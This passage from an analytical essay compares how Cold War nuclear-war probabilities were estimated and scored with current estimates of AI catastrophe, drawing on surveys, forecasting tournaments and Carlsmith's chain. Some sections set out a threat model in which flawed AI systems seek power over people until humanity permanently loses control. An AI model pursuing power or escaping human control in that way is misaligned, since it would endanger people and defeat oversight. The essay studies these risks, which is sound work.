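The last column makes these figures look more comparable than they are. The Hirshleifer, RAND consensus, Joint Chiefs, civil defence and FEMA figures come secondhand from ajj's compilation, and Kennedy's comes from Sorensen. The Harvard and MIT forecast comes from news reports by Burns and in Time. The events covered range from a few bombs going off to a full-scale exchange, and the two Cuban figures leave out every other danger of the period. Lundgren made his estimate retrospectively in 2013 and had already allowed for the fact that no war occurred, so scoring him against that fact would count it twice.

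### Forty-two quiet years

The evidence for scoring the other estimates is a single 42-year stretch without a nuclear war. If the annual risk was always p, the chance of that outcome was (1 − p)^42. The last column below shows the chance of no war at an annual risk of 0.1%, divided by the chance at each other rate. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours 0.1% over the other rate.

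| Annual probability | Chance of 42 years without nuclear war | How strongly the record favours 0.1% over this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 80 to 1 |
| 2% | 43% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 66% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 81% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 96% | Even |

The absence of nuclear war from 1949 to 1991 is strong evidence against a rate of 10% a year, but weak evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.1%. Someone who thought in 1949 that the three rates were equally likely should by 1991 have put less than 1% on the 10% rate, about 40% on the 1% rate and 59% on the 0.1% rate. The record would favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without nuclear war.

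By the usual 5% standard, 42 years without nuclear war rule out a constant annual risk above about 6.9%. Only Hirshleifer's and Snow's figures are higher. Hirshleifer's 10% could still have been right for the 1950s, since at that risk the chance of ten years without nuclear war was 35%.

A record without nuclear war also automatically favours lower estimates. FEMA's figure does better than the Joint Chiefs', which does better than the Delphi panel's, and an estimate of zero would beat them all. One war would have changed the order. If it had come in the last of the 42 years, the record would have favoured 1% a year over 0.1% by about seven to one, which is much stronger evidence than 42 years without war provide for the lower figure.

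### False predictions and unreasonable ones

A prediction can turn out false without having been unreasonable. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and one battle isn't enough to tell which. The standard solution is to evaluate many judgments together. Nobody can do that for the Cold War estimates, which nearly all concern the same few decades, so the reasoning behind them matters at least as much as the outcome.

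Snow claimed certainty, so a single failure would refute him and he could not use the general's excuse. His prediction applied only if the superpowers reached no agreement on tests, so whether it failed depends on whether the partial ban they signed in 1963 counts as one. They went on testing underground, and the arms race continued. China tested a bomb in October 1964, well within the six years he had allowed, but the several other states he expected did not follow. The conventional explosives in some American hydrogen bombs went off when bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, but Snow plainly meant nuclear explosions.

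Snow's certainty was unreasonable when he claimed it, because he had no figure for the chance that a weapon would explode. His prediction may still not have been false, since the partial ban arguably released him from it. If he had said only that another ten years of the arms race carried a serious risk of an explosion, those ten years would hardly count against him.

The five Harvard and MIT specialists were more careful. If "likely" meant 50%, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war was 50%, and if it meant 75%, the chance was 25%. A risk of 1% a year implies a 78% chance. The absence of a nuclear war therefore favours the 1% estimate over theirs by between 1.6 and 3 to one, which is only weak evidence that they were too pessimistic. The version of the forecast that Burns reported also applied only if the superpowers continued the arms race. By 1991 they had signed treaties cutting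 both their medium-range and their long-range missiles, so it is doubtful that the forecast still applied in the last eight years.

If the condition held, their prediction was false, though understandable. India had tested a nuclear device that year, and nobody knew how many countries would follow.

### Records that only survivors can read

These calculations all assume that the years without nuclear war are reliable evidence of the risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2010 article, "Anthropic Shadow", that such records can mislead. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to study it, so anyone looking back will find none in their own past, however likely it was. The article dealt mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but the argument extends to nuclear war.

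A simple formula shows how much difference this could make. Let P be the chance of a war during the period, and let Q be the share of people it would remove from the ranks of those who later look back. Among the people who are left to look back, the expected share who see a quiet record is:

(1 − P) ÷ (1 − P × Q)

If Q is 0, this is the ordinary chance of a quiet record. If Q is 1, everyone who looks back sees a quiet record whatever the risk was, so the record is no evidence of the risk. Lundgren considers a severe case in which nuclear war and a famine caused by smoke blocking the sunlight would have killed 80% of the world's population. With Q at 0.8, about 6% of those looking back would see 42 quiet years if the annual risk had been 10%, compared with 90% if it had been 1%. They would therefore be about 16 times as likely to see a quiet record at 1% risk as at 10%, instead of 55 times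 as likely if Q were 0.

So the objection weakens the record a good deal, but makes it useless only if a war would have left almost nobody alive. Billions of people would have survived some of the events in the table, such as the accidental explosion of one of Snow's bombs or a limited war between two small nuclear powers. Historians would have written about such events, so their absence counts in full as evidence.

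Philosophers also dispute whether anyone should make this correction. In a story by John Leslie, all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss the prisoner. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, someone alive in 1949 could have said in advance that reaching 1991 without a nuclear war would surprise her if the risk was 10% a year, but not if it was 1%, so she learned something about the risk when she reached 1991 without one. This reasoning seems right for people who lived through the period, but it is less obvious for someone born in 1995, who might never have existed if there had been a war.

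### Luck or safeguards

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has a different objection to drawing comfort from the record. In a 2017 article on luck in nuclear crises, he argued that scholars and officials overestimate how well governments controlled events, because in some cases the controls failed or had nothing to do with the escape. The known incidents include such cases, but also cases where safeguards worked. One worked in November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack and officers checked with the radar and satellite stations. In Ketov's account of the submarine B-59, however, the captain could not get below to fire his torpedo because a signalling officer happened to be blocking the stairway.

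Lundgren's calculation shows how much can depend on the reading of one incident. He began with twenty American mishaps listed by Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and doubled the number to allow for the more secretive Soviet side. He then added cases that Phillips had left out, and gave a false warning of a missile attack ten times the weight of an ordinary mishap in a calm period. He counted the false alarm that Petrov declined to pass on in September 1983 as the one occasion when someone had mistaken a mishap for enemy action.

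Lundgren counts the Petrov incident as a failure of the Soviet safeguards, which is surprising because Petrov judged the alarm correctly. Lundgren reasons that Petrov had no hard evidence that the alarm was false and was expected to report it as real, so the system failed and he happened to correct the mistake. On this reading, the chance that a mishap would cause a nuclear war during the Cold War was about 35%, compared with about 15% if the incident is left out. Lundgren accepts that one could also see Petrov as a lieutenant colonel doing his job, in which case the incident is evidence that the safeguards worked. More than half of the estimated risk from mishaps therefore depends on a judgment about what Petrov was supposed to do.

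A long list of near misses is also less alarming than it looks. Phillips guessed that each near miss had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, or perhaps 10%. The chance of getting through forty of them without a war is 67% at a 1% risk each, but only 1.5% at 10%. The more near misses there were, the harder it is to believe that a typical one came very close to war. Forty without a war rule out, at the 5% level, an average risk above about 7% each. If historians found another forty, that limit would fall to about 4%, and the highest plausible total risk would stay about the same.

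The best reply to the argument from luck is that a near miss shows that something went wrong, but also that something stopped it. A system that catches forty errors out of forty may be good at catching them. Pelopidas could answer that it matters what stopped each error. An officer who telephones a radar station will probably be able to do it again, but nobody should count on a blocked stairway. Saying that the world was lucky means that the probability of war was high. Supporting that claim requires evidence that a count of incidents doesn't provide about how each one might have continued, such as whether a weapon was ready to fire and whether anyone would have obeyed the order.

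Lundgren tried to combine these considerations. For the Cuban crisis he started with a 21% chance of nuclear war, halfway between Bundy's 1% and the middle of Kennedy's range, then lowered it to 11.5% to account for the peaceful outcome. That is a big drop for a single outcome, and it depends on how he set up the calculation. If he had simply treated Kennedy and Bundy as equally likely to be right, the figure would have fallen only to 16%.

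Lundgren's total for crises and mishaps was 44%. It rose to 61% when he added the chance of a conventional world war turning nuclear and allowed for more crises and alarms than actually occurred. He also tested his assumptions by halving or doubling them. Setting all seven assumptions behind the 44% to their optimistic values gave 7%, and setting them all to their pessimistic values gave 91%. These correspond to about 0.2% and 5.4% a year, a range that includes most of the estimates in the table. He concluded that nuclear war had been more likely than not during the Cold War, but his calculation is also consistent with a much lower probability.

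### Smaller claims with better evidence

Some of the claims about individual components are easier to check. For much of the Cold War, American planners judged their forces by how well they would survive a massive surprise attack. Scouras argues that the accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms that have since come to light were probably more likely to lead to nuclear use than a deliberate decision to attack. The Delphi panel had partly recognized this by 1964, when it assigned 82% of the danger to escalation and only 7% to a surprise attack. Its 11% for inadvertence looks low compared with Lundgren's figures, in which mishaps carried more than twice the risk of deliberate war in a crisis. But many of the mishaps he counted occurred during crises, and the pressure to launch on warning became much stronger after 1964.

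The archives suggest that the planners gave too little attention to ways a nuclear war could start other than a surprise attack, such as a false alarm. The planners could reasonably reply that false alarms leave logs and witnesses, while a leader who considers a surprise attack and gives up the idea because enemy submarines would survive may leave no record.

The 50% estimate by Wallace and his colleagues never had a fair test, because it assumed a lengthy crisis at a time when the superpowers would launch on warning. Lundgren dates the last Cold War crisis to 1973, over the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the first known false alarm of the most dangerous kind to 1979. Unless Able Archer counts as a crisis, the two conditions never occurred together. Lundgren's own model gives a crisis like the Cuban one a 14% chance of leading to nuclear war in the earlier period and 37%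 in the later one, so he agrees with them that the risk rose, though not by how much. Both later-period estimates are for a crisis, so the absence of nuclear war in the 1980s is not evidence against either.

Forecasts of how many countries would build nuclear weapons had a much clearer outcome. In March 1963 President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on how one counts India and Israel. Schelling was also wrong to predict that by 1999 the world would control nuclear weapons no better than handguns or heroin. At the end of that year eight states had nuclear weapons, and South Africa had built a few and dismantled them.

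Many forecasters assumed that a large share of the countries that could build a bomb would do so. Sweden, West Germany and Japan all had the industry for a nuclear programme but stopped short of a weapon. NSC 68 had similarly inferred too much from what the Soviet Union would be able to do. Warnings of rapid proliferation may also have helped to prevent it, since fear of it was a reason for the 1968 treaty in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Kennedy's forecast is hard to call false because it included an "unless", but his figure of fifteen or twenty still seems higher than the number of governments that wanted a bomb.

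American intelligence did better when it considered countries one at a time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign governments intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those Miller could test were correct. The assessments were very inaccurate in the late 1950s and very accurate in the 1960s, which he attributes to analysts learning from their early failures. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because most countries never built a bomb and an analyst who always answered "no" would also have been right much of the time. Learning to say "no" more often would still have been an improvement, but the analysts could learn this only because they saw within a few years which countries had gone ahead, whereas analysts of nuclear war had no failures of that kind to learn from.

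### Testing the forecasters

Researchers have also tested whether specialists in world politics are good at forecasting in general. In 1972 the political scientist Lloyd Jensen published a comparison of academics, officials and journalists. Philip Tetlock began a much longer project in the 1980s and published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a passage quoted by ayjay (2010), 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on political and economic trends made 82,361 predictions over about two decades. They gave probabilities to several possible outcomes for each question, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada.

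Collins summarises the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts had an average of twelve years' experience, and most had doctorates, but their forecasts were barely more accurate than assigning each of three outcomes a probability of one third. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. More experience did not make them more accurate, and forecasting in their own field made them more confident but no more accurate. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything by one large theory.

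In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, written with Karvetski and colleagues, Tetlock himself objects that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. His 2005 book dealt mainly with forecasts of one to five years, so it could not show that longer ones were futile. Still, people have often taken its findings to mean that expertise is worthless.

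The later study scored forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and test a weapon, specialists averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057. Over 25 years, the answer to five of the 42 questions was yes, so always predicting "no change" would have scored 0.12. Specialists easily beat that rule over the longer periods. On changes to national borders, specialists and generalists scored about the same, at 0.097 and 0.092.

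Tetlock and colleagues expected proliferation specialists to exaggerate a danger that made their own work seem important. Specialists and other forecasters both overestimated it, but the specialists did so less. This is a point in favour of the officials and arms-control experts whose interests made their estimates suspect, though the evidence comes from very few people. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists.

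Results are less encouraging for predictions of what leaders decide in a conflict, the component closest to the centre of the problem. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a publisher's announcement of a study by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, quotes Green as saying that experts' predictions of such decisions are "of little value in terms of accuracy" and produce false confidence. The students Brown tested at RAND were also overconfident, so this fault is not limited to experts.

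Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, credits the other panels in RAND's Delphi study with foreseeing artificial organs and automatic translation. But they expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, and it was already 7.8 billion in 2020. Population changes slowly and governments count it regularly. The war panel had no such steady, regularly measured trend to work from, so its 10% estimate deserves at least as much doubt.

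Forecasters have rarely had to predict nuclear use itself in a form that anyone could score. In 1997 Tetlock asked his 34 participants how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, the last of which ends in 2097. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anything below 5% was rounded to zero. An annual risk of 0.1% gives about 1% over ten years, and one of 0.4% gives about 4%, so people who held either estimate would have answered zero for that period.

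## What carries over to estimates of AI catastrophe

Forecasts of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) are even harder to score than forecasts of nuclear use, yet people have published many more of them. Some forecasters compare the two dangers directly. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The statement compared these risks as priorities and did not estimate their probabilities.

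The philosopher Toby Ord gave odds of human extinction over roughly the next century, which two papers quote secondhand. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his figure for AI as about 10%, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the one for nuclear war as about one in 1,000. This hundredfold difference applies only to extinction. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would leave most of humanity alive, so someone could accept both figures and still think such a war more likely than any disaster caused by AI.

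*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that comparing the threat from AI to a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's worst dangers. It proposes nuclear winter as a better parallel, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the explosions. If AI causes harm in a similarly indirect way, forecasters may struggle to agree on when the catastrophe has happened.

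*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats nuclear war as something that might delay AI. It lists forecasts of imminent nuclear war, collected in the autumn of 2022, that range from 1.6% (Samotsvety, for a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year) to 17% (the physicist Max Tegmark, for a global nuclear war). Anyone who includes nuclear war in a forecast about AI therefore also has to settle the older dispute about who can estimate its probability.

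### What developers know

Physicists could show that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they had no special knowledge of whether leaders would use it. Teller thought the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour. AI developers do know something about the likelihood of a catastrophe, because in many scenarios it starts when a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, and the people who train and test these systems can study how often that happens.

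Much of the question still falls outside developers' field. They have no special insight into how governments will respond to a warning, whether a rival company will copy a dangerous product, or how well hospitals and banks would cope with an attack. They may not understand their own systems very well either. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, argued that it and its rival OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control or understand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His former colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make Anthropic's systems follow human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

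Other insiders have given similar or higher figures. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade concedes that it found these people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

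It is unclear whether the insiders' interests raise or lower their estimates. A company may gain if people believe its product is enormously powerful, while an employee who resigns in protest loses a salary. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned odds of about 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to build the technology. They may think that their rivals would be more careless, or that the benefits justify the risk, so continuing to build it doesn't show that their figures are insincere.

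Some insiders still prefer words to numbers when they describe the risk. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, the kind of phrase Sherman Kent wanted tied to numerical odds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given a number. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that a 10% chance within a decade seemed reasonable.

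### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys include people outside the few leading AI companies. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026. The figures below come secondhand from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

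AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

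The median doubled, but opinion may have moved less than that suggests. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people in the middle change their minds.

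Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. It is hard to see why the second event should come 56 years after the first, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

The low response rate is a further reason for caution. If, for illustration, the 90% who did not reply would have given an average of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%, a third of the published mean. Nobody knows what the non-respondents would have answered, and they may just have been busy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes doubts about its method to misunderstandings.

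An event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. The organisers asked people who had come to hear about the danger almost the same question, and the median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The AI Impacts sample is probably skewed in the opposite direction in one respect, because leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list. It therefore likely includes too few of the people who know most about the newest systems. Its respondents also answered before the events of 2025 and 2026.

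### Forecasters who judged both dangers

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered both nuclear war and AI, so the estimates can be compared directly. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 4% that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. For AI, their median was about 2%, and the AI specialists' was 12%.

A similar gap appears in the institute's 2024 nuclear study, where the specialists' figure was five times the superforecasters'. Specialists may give higher estimates because they know more about their danger, or because people who expect disasters choose to study them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) found some support for the second explanation in the tournament's data, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear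 war and pandemics. The third of participants most worried about AI even put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, at 0.14% by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' median of 0.05%.

Knowledge of AI can't explain a higher estimate for asteroids, so temperament or a general habit of choosing larger numbers must account for some of the gap. The lower figures could still be wrong, because superforecasters could underestimate risks of every kind and still do well on short-term questions.

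Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, report the tournament's extinction estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The median was 3% for AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. A quarter of the specialists gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave an estimate near zero. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading each other, but few changed their minds. RAND's Delphi panels had usually converged, partly because of mild social pressure, so the tournament's lack of agreement may be a strength.

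The institute later studied why the groups disagreed and, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. This fits the pattern in the asteroid figures and suggests that more facts about AI would not be enough to make the two groups agree.

AI researchers may still disagree partly because they know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The term "AI expert" therefore covers people with quite different knowledge, much as "scientist" did when Wohlstetter and Zuckerman argued about who understood strategy.

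### The 2026 panel

The institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, with a wider membership. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on responses from 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked panellists for the probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, once assuming that AI progressed slowly until 2030 and once assuming that it progressed rapidly. The expert medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

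| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way separates the speed of progress, which AI researchers study, from its consequences for society. It also shows how much disagreement about speed affects the total risk. Ignoring intermediate speeds, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets a total risk of 4% by 2100, and someone who gives it a 75% chance gets 8%, only twice as much. The extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more, so most of that disagreement must have been about what powerful systems would do or how people would respond.

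The 2022 specialists had put the chance of the same event at 12%, higher than the 2026 panel's median even assuming rapid progress. The later estimate was lower, despite enormous improvements in AI, most likely because the institute asked different people. A panel's organisers can change its estimate considerably by deciding whether economists count as experts on AI.

The panel agreed more about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%. Both groups of forecasters gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. The institute can score the 2031 forecast within a few years, which nobody could do for a forecast of nuclear war. The score could show who judges AI accidents well, though not who is right about extinction.

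Even a careful survey can go wrong in the questions it asks. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the first report on its LEAP panel because one question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgments. Predicting that 20% of a panel will believe something is different from giving it a 20% chance of being true.

### Carlsmith's chain

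The closest counterpart to Hellman's calculation is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The second column below is only a rough suggestion of who could judge each step.

| Step | Who might know most about it |
|---|---|
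| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful systems that plan and act | AI researchers |
| People have strong incentives to build them | Economists, company executives |
| Systems with the intended aims are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look worth using | AI safety researchers |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power over people, with serious effects | Researchers who test AI systems |
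| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | Security specialists, political scientists |
| That loss is a catastrophe | Philosophers |

In May 2022 Carlsmith put the overall probability at more than 10%. He called his probabilities unstable and subjective, and he recognised that an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Someone who gives each of six steps 68% gets a result of about 10%. If they then add two more necessary steps at 90% each, the result falls to about 8%, even if both steps are in fact practically certain.

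Modest errors in the same direction also compound. Three estimates that were each three times too high gave a risk 27 times too high. Lowering every step from 68% to 56% reduces the overall probability to 3%, and raising every step to 80% increases it to 26%. Few people could justify choosing 68% over 56% or 80%.

Carlsmith, like Hellman, regarded his result as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, but this holds only if his probabilities are right. Estimating the six steps also requires at least four kinds of specialist, and Carlsmith estimated them all himself. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets out a different chain with four components and reports no known attempt to ask experts to estimate them. It instead addresses how much risk of doom a society should accept in return for faster growth, a question that economists are better placed to answer.

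Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, carried the uncertainty about each step through the whole chain. He got a best estimate of about 1.6% and concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. A few very high estimates can dominate an average, as Bates argues and as the gap between the means and medians in the official estimates of 1970 also showed. But a government can't ignore the high estimates unless it has grounds for thinking them wrong.

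### Several kinds of 10%

The Cold War's favourite estimate was 1% a year. For AI it is 10%, usually with no indication of how much time it covers.

| Whose figure | Event | Deadline | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similar disempowerment | None | Cannot be calculated |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity in five years | 2100 | 0.14% |
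| Carlsmith, more than 10% | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | More than 0.2% |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | Ten years | 1% |
| Hubinger, more than 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | More than 1% |

Hinton's annual risk is about seven times the LEAP experts', even though the event he describes is much worse. Their agreement on 10% therefore shows little agreement about the risk. The figure also spreads easily. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers typically answered about 10% when given the AI Impacts question. The models had probably learned this figure from published surveys, so their answers add no evidence beyond those surveys. The same may be true of estimates from people who have read the surveys.

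Definitions of catastrophe differ even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems that develop dangerous capabilities (NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*). The LEAP experts put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 1%.

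The two panels need not disagree. The Delphi panel counted as a catastrophe a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

Another difficulty is that the AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. During the Cold War, Lackey and Kavka treated nuclear war and Soviet domination as separate disasters, and their disagreement depended on comparing the two. Someone who answers 10% to the AI Impacts question could mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

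### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard all these probabilities. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers use past cases, but nothing comparable to human extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers use theory as well, calculating the risk of a large asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones and the physics of an impact, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which in their view lets a forecaster offer a number without giving reasons.

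Rapoport had raised a similar objection to estimates of nuclear war. Scoblic and Rosenberg conceded the lack of past cases but thought dividing the question into smaller ones helped. This approach helps less with AI because no one has seen an AI system try to take control of a country, whereas political scientists can count past crises between nuclear powers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't identify the right forecaster. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to detect the difference with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

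This is too pessimistic about testing, because someone could ask both people only about rare events. If the second gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and was right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise elsewhere, is that skill in judging rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

The same difficulty affects low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk assumes the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

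P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 1%. The total risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the original estimate. The same reasoning counts against extreme estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, puts that risk at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. If there were a 30% chance that Yampolskiy's argument was flawed, and the risk in that case were 10%, the total would fall to about 72%.

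The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid choosing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch in 1986 without statistics from large trials. It argues that risk management always uses imprecise and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) also defends assigning probabilities to unique and rare events. Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, observed that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument (AI Snake Oil). Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a judgment about probabilities.

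Englander's objection seems right, though it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that the estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1% and 10% to decide a policy, much as the National Academies committee did about nuclear war. They recommend measures that help over a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one. Iklé's locks met that standard. A ban on more powerful AI might not, because it would sacrifice a lot if the danger proved small, and someone deciding whether to accept that loss needs at least a rough idea of the risk.

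### Faster change and more developers

The absence of nuclear war for 42 years was weak evidence about the yearly risk, and the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence about the risk from AI. Nuclear weapons that could destroy a country existed for most of the Cold War, but until recently AI systems were too limited to cause a global catastrophe, so both optimists and pessimists expected none. Surviving the next ten years would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the chance of extinction in that decade were 0.1% as it would be if the chance were 10%, so another quiet decade would also be weak evidence.

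The systems could also change greatly within those ten years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and argues that this could compress years of progress into months. If so, a safety record from one generation of systems would be weak evidence about the next. NORAD's engineers also changed their equipment, but a missile still took about 30 minutes to arrive in 1990, as it had in 1960.

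AI also has more actors to watch. The 241 models that answered the AI Impacts question came from 33 developers, whereas eight states had nuclear weapons at the end of 1999. Most of those developers are probably well behind the leaders, so 33 overstates the number who could cause a catastrophe soon. Still, anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it in minutes, while a country needs scarce material and years of work to build a bomb.

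Forecasters of nuclear proliferation were wrong because they assumed that most countries that could build a bomb would. AI developers could show similar restraint. SMARTmania reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Irving thought this inadequate because companies could stop on their own. A good forecast would need to predict whose view will prevail, and a computer scientist's training doesn't help with that.

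### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a near miss

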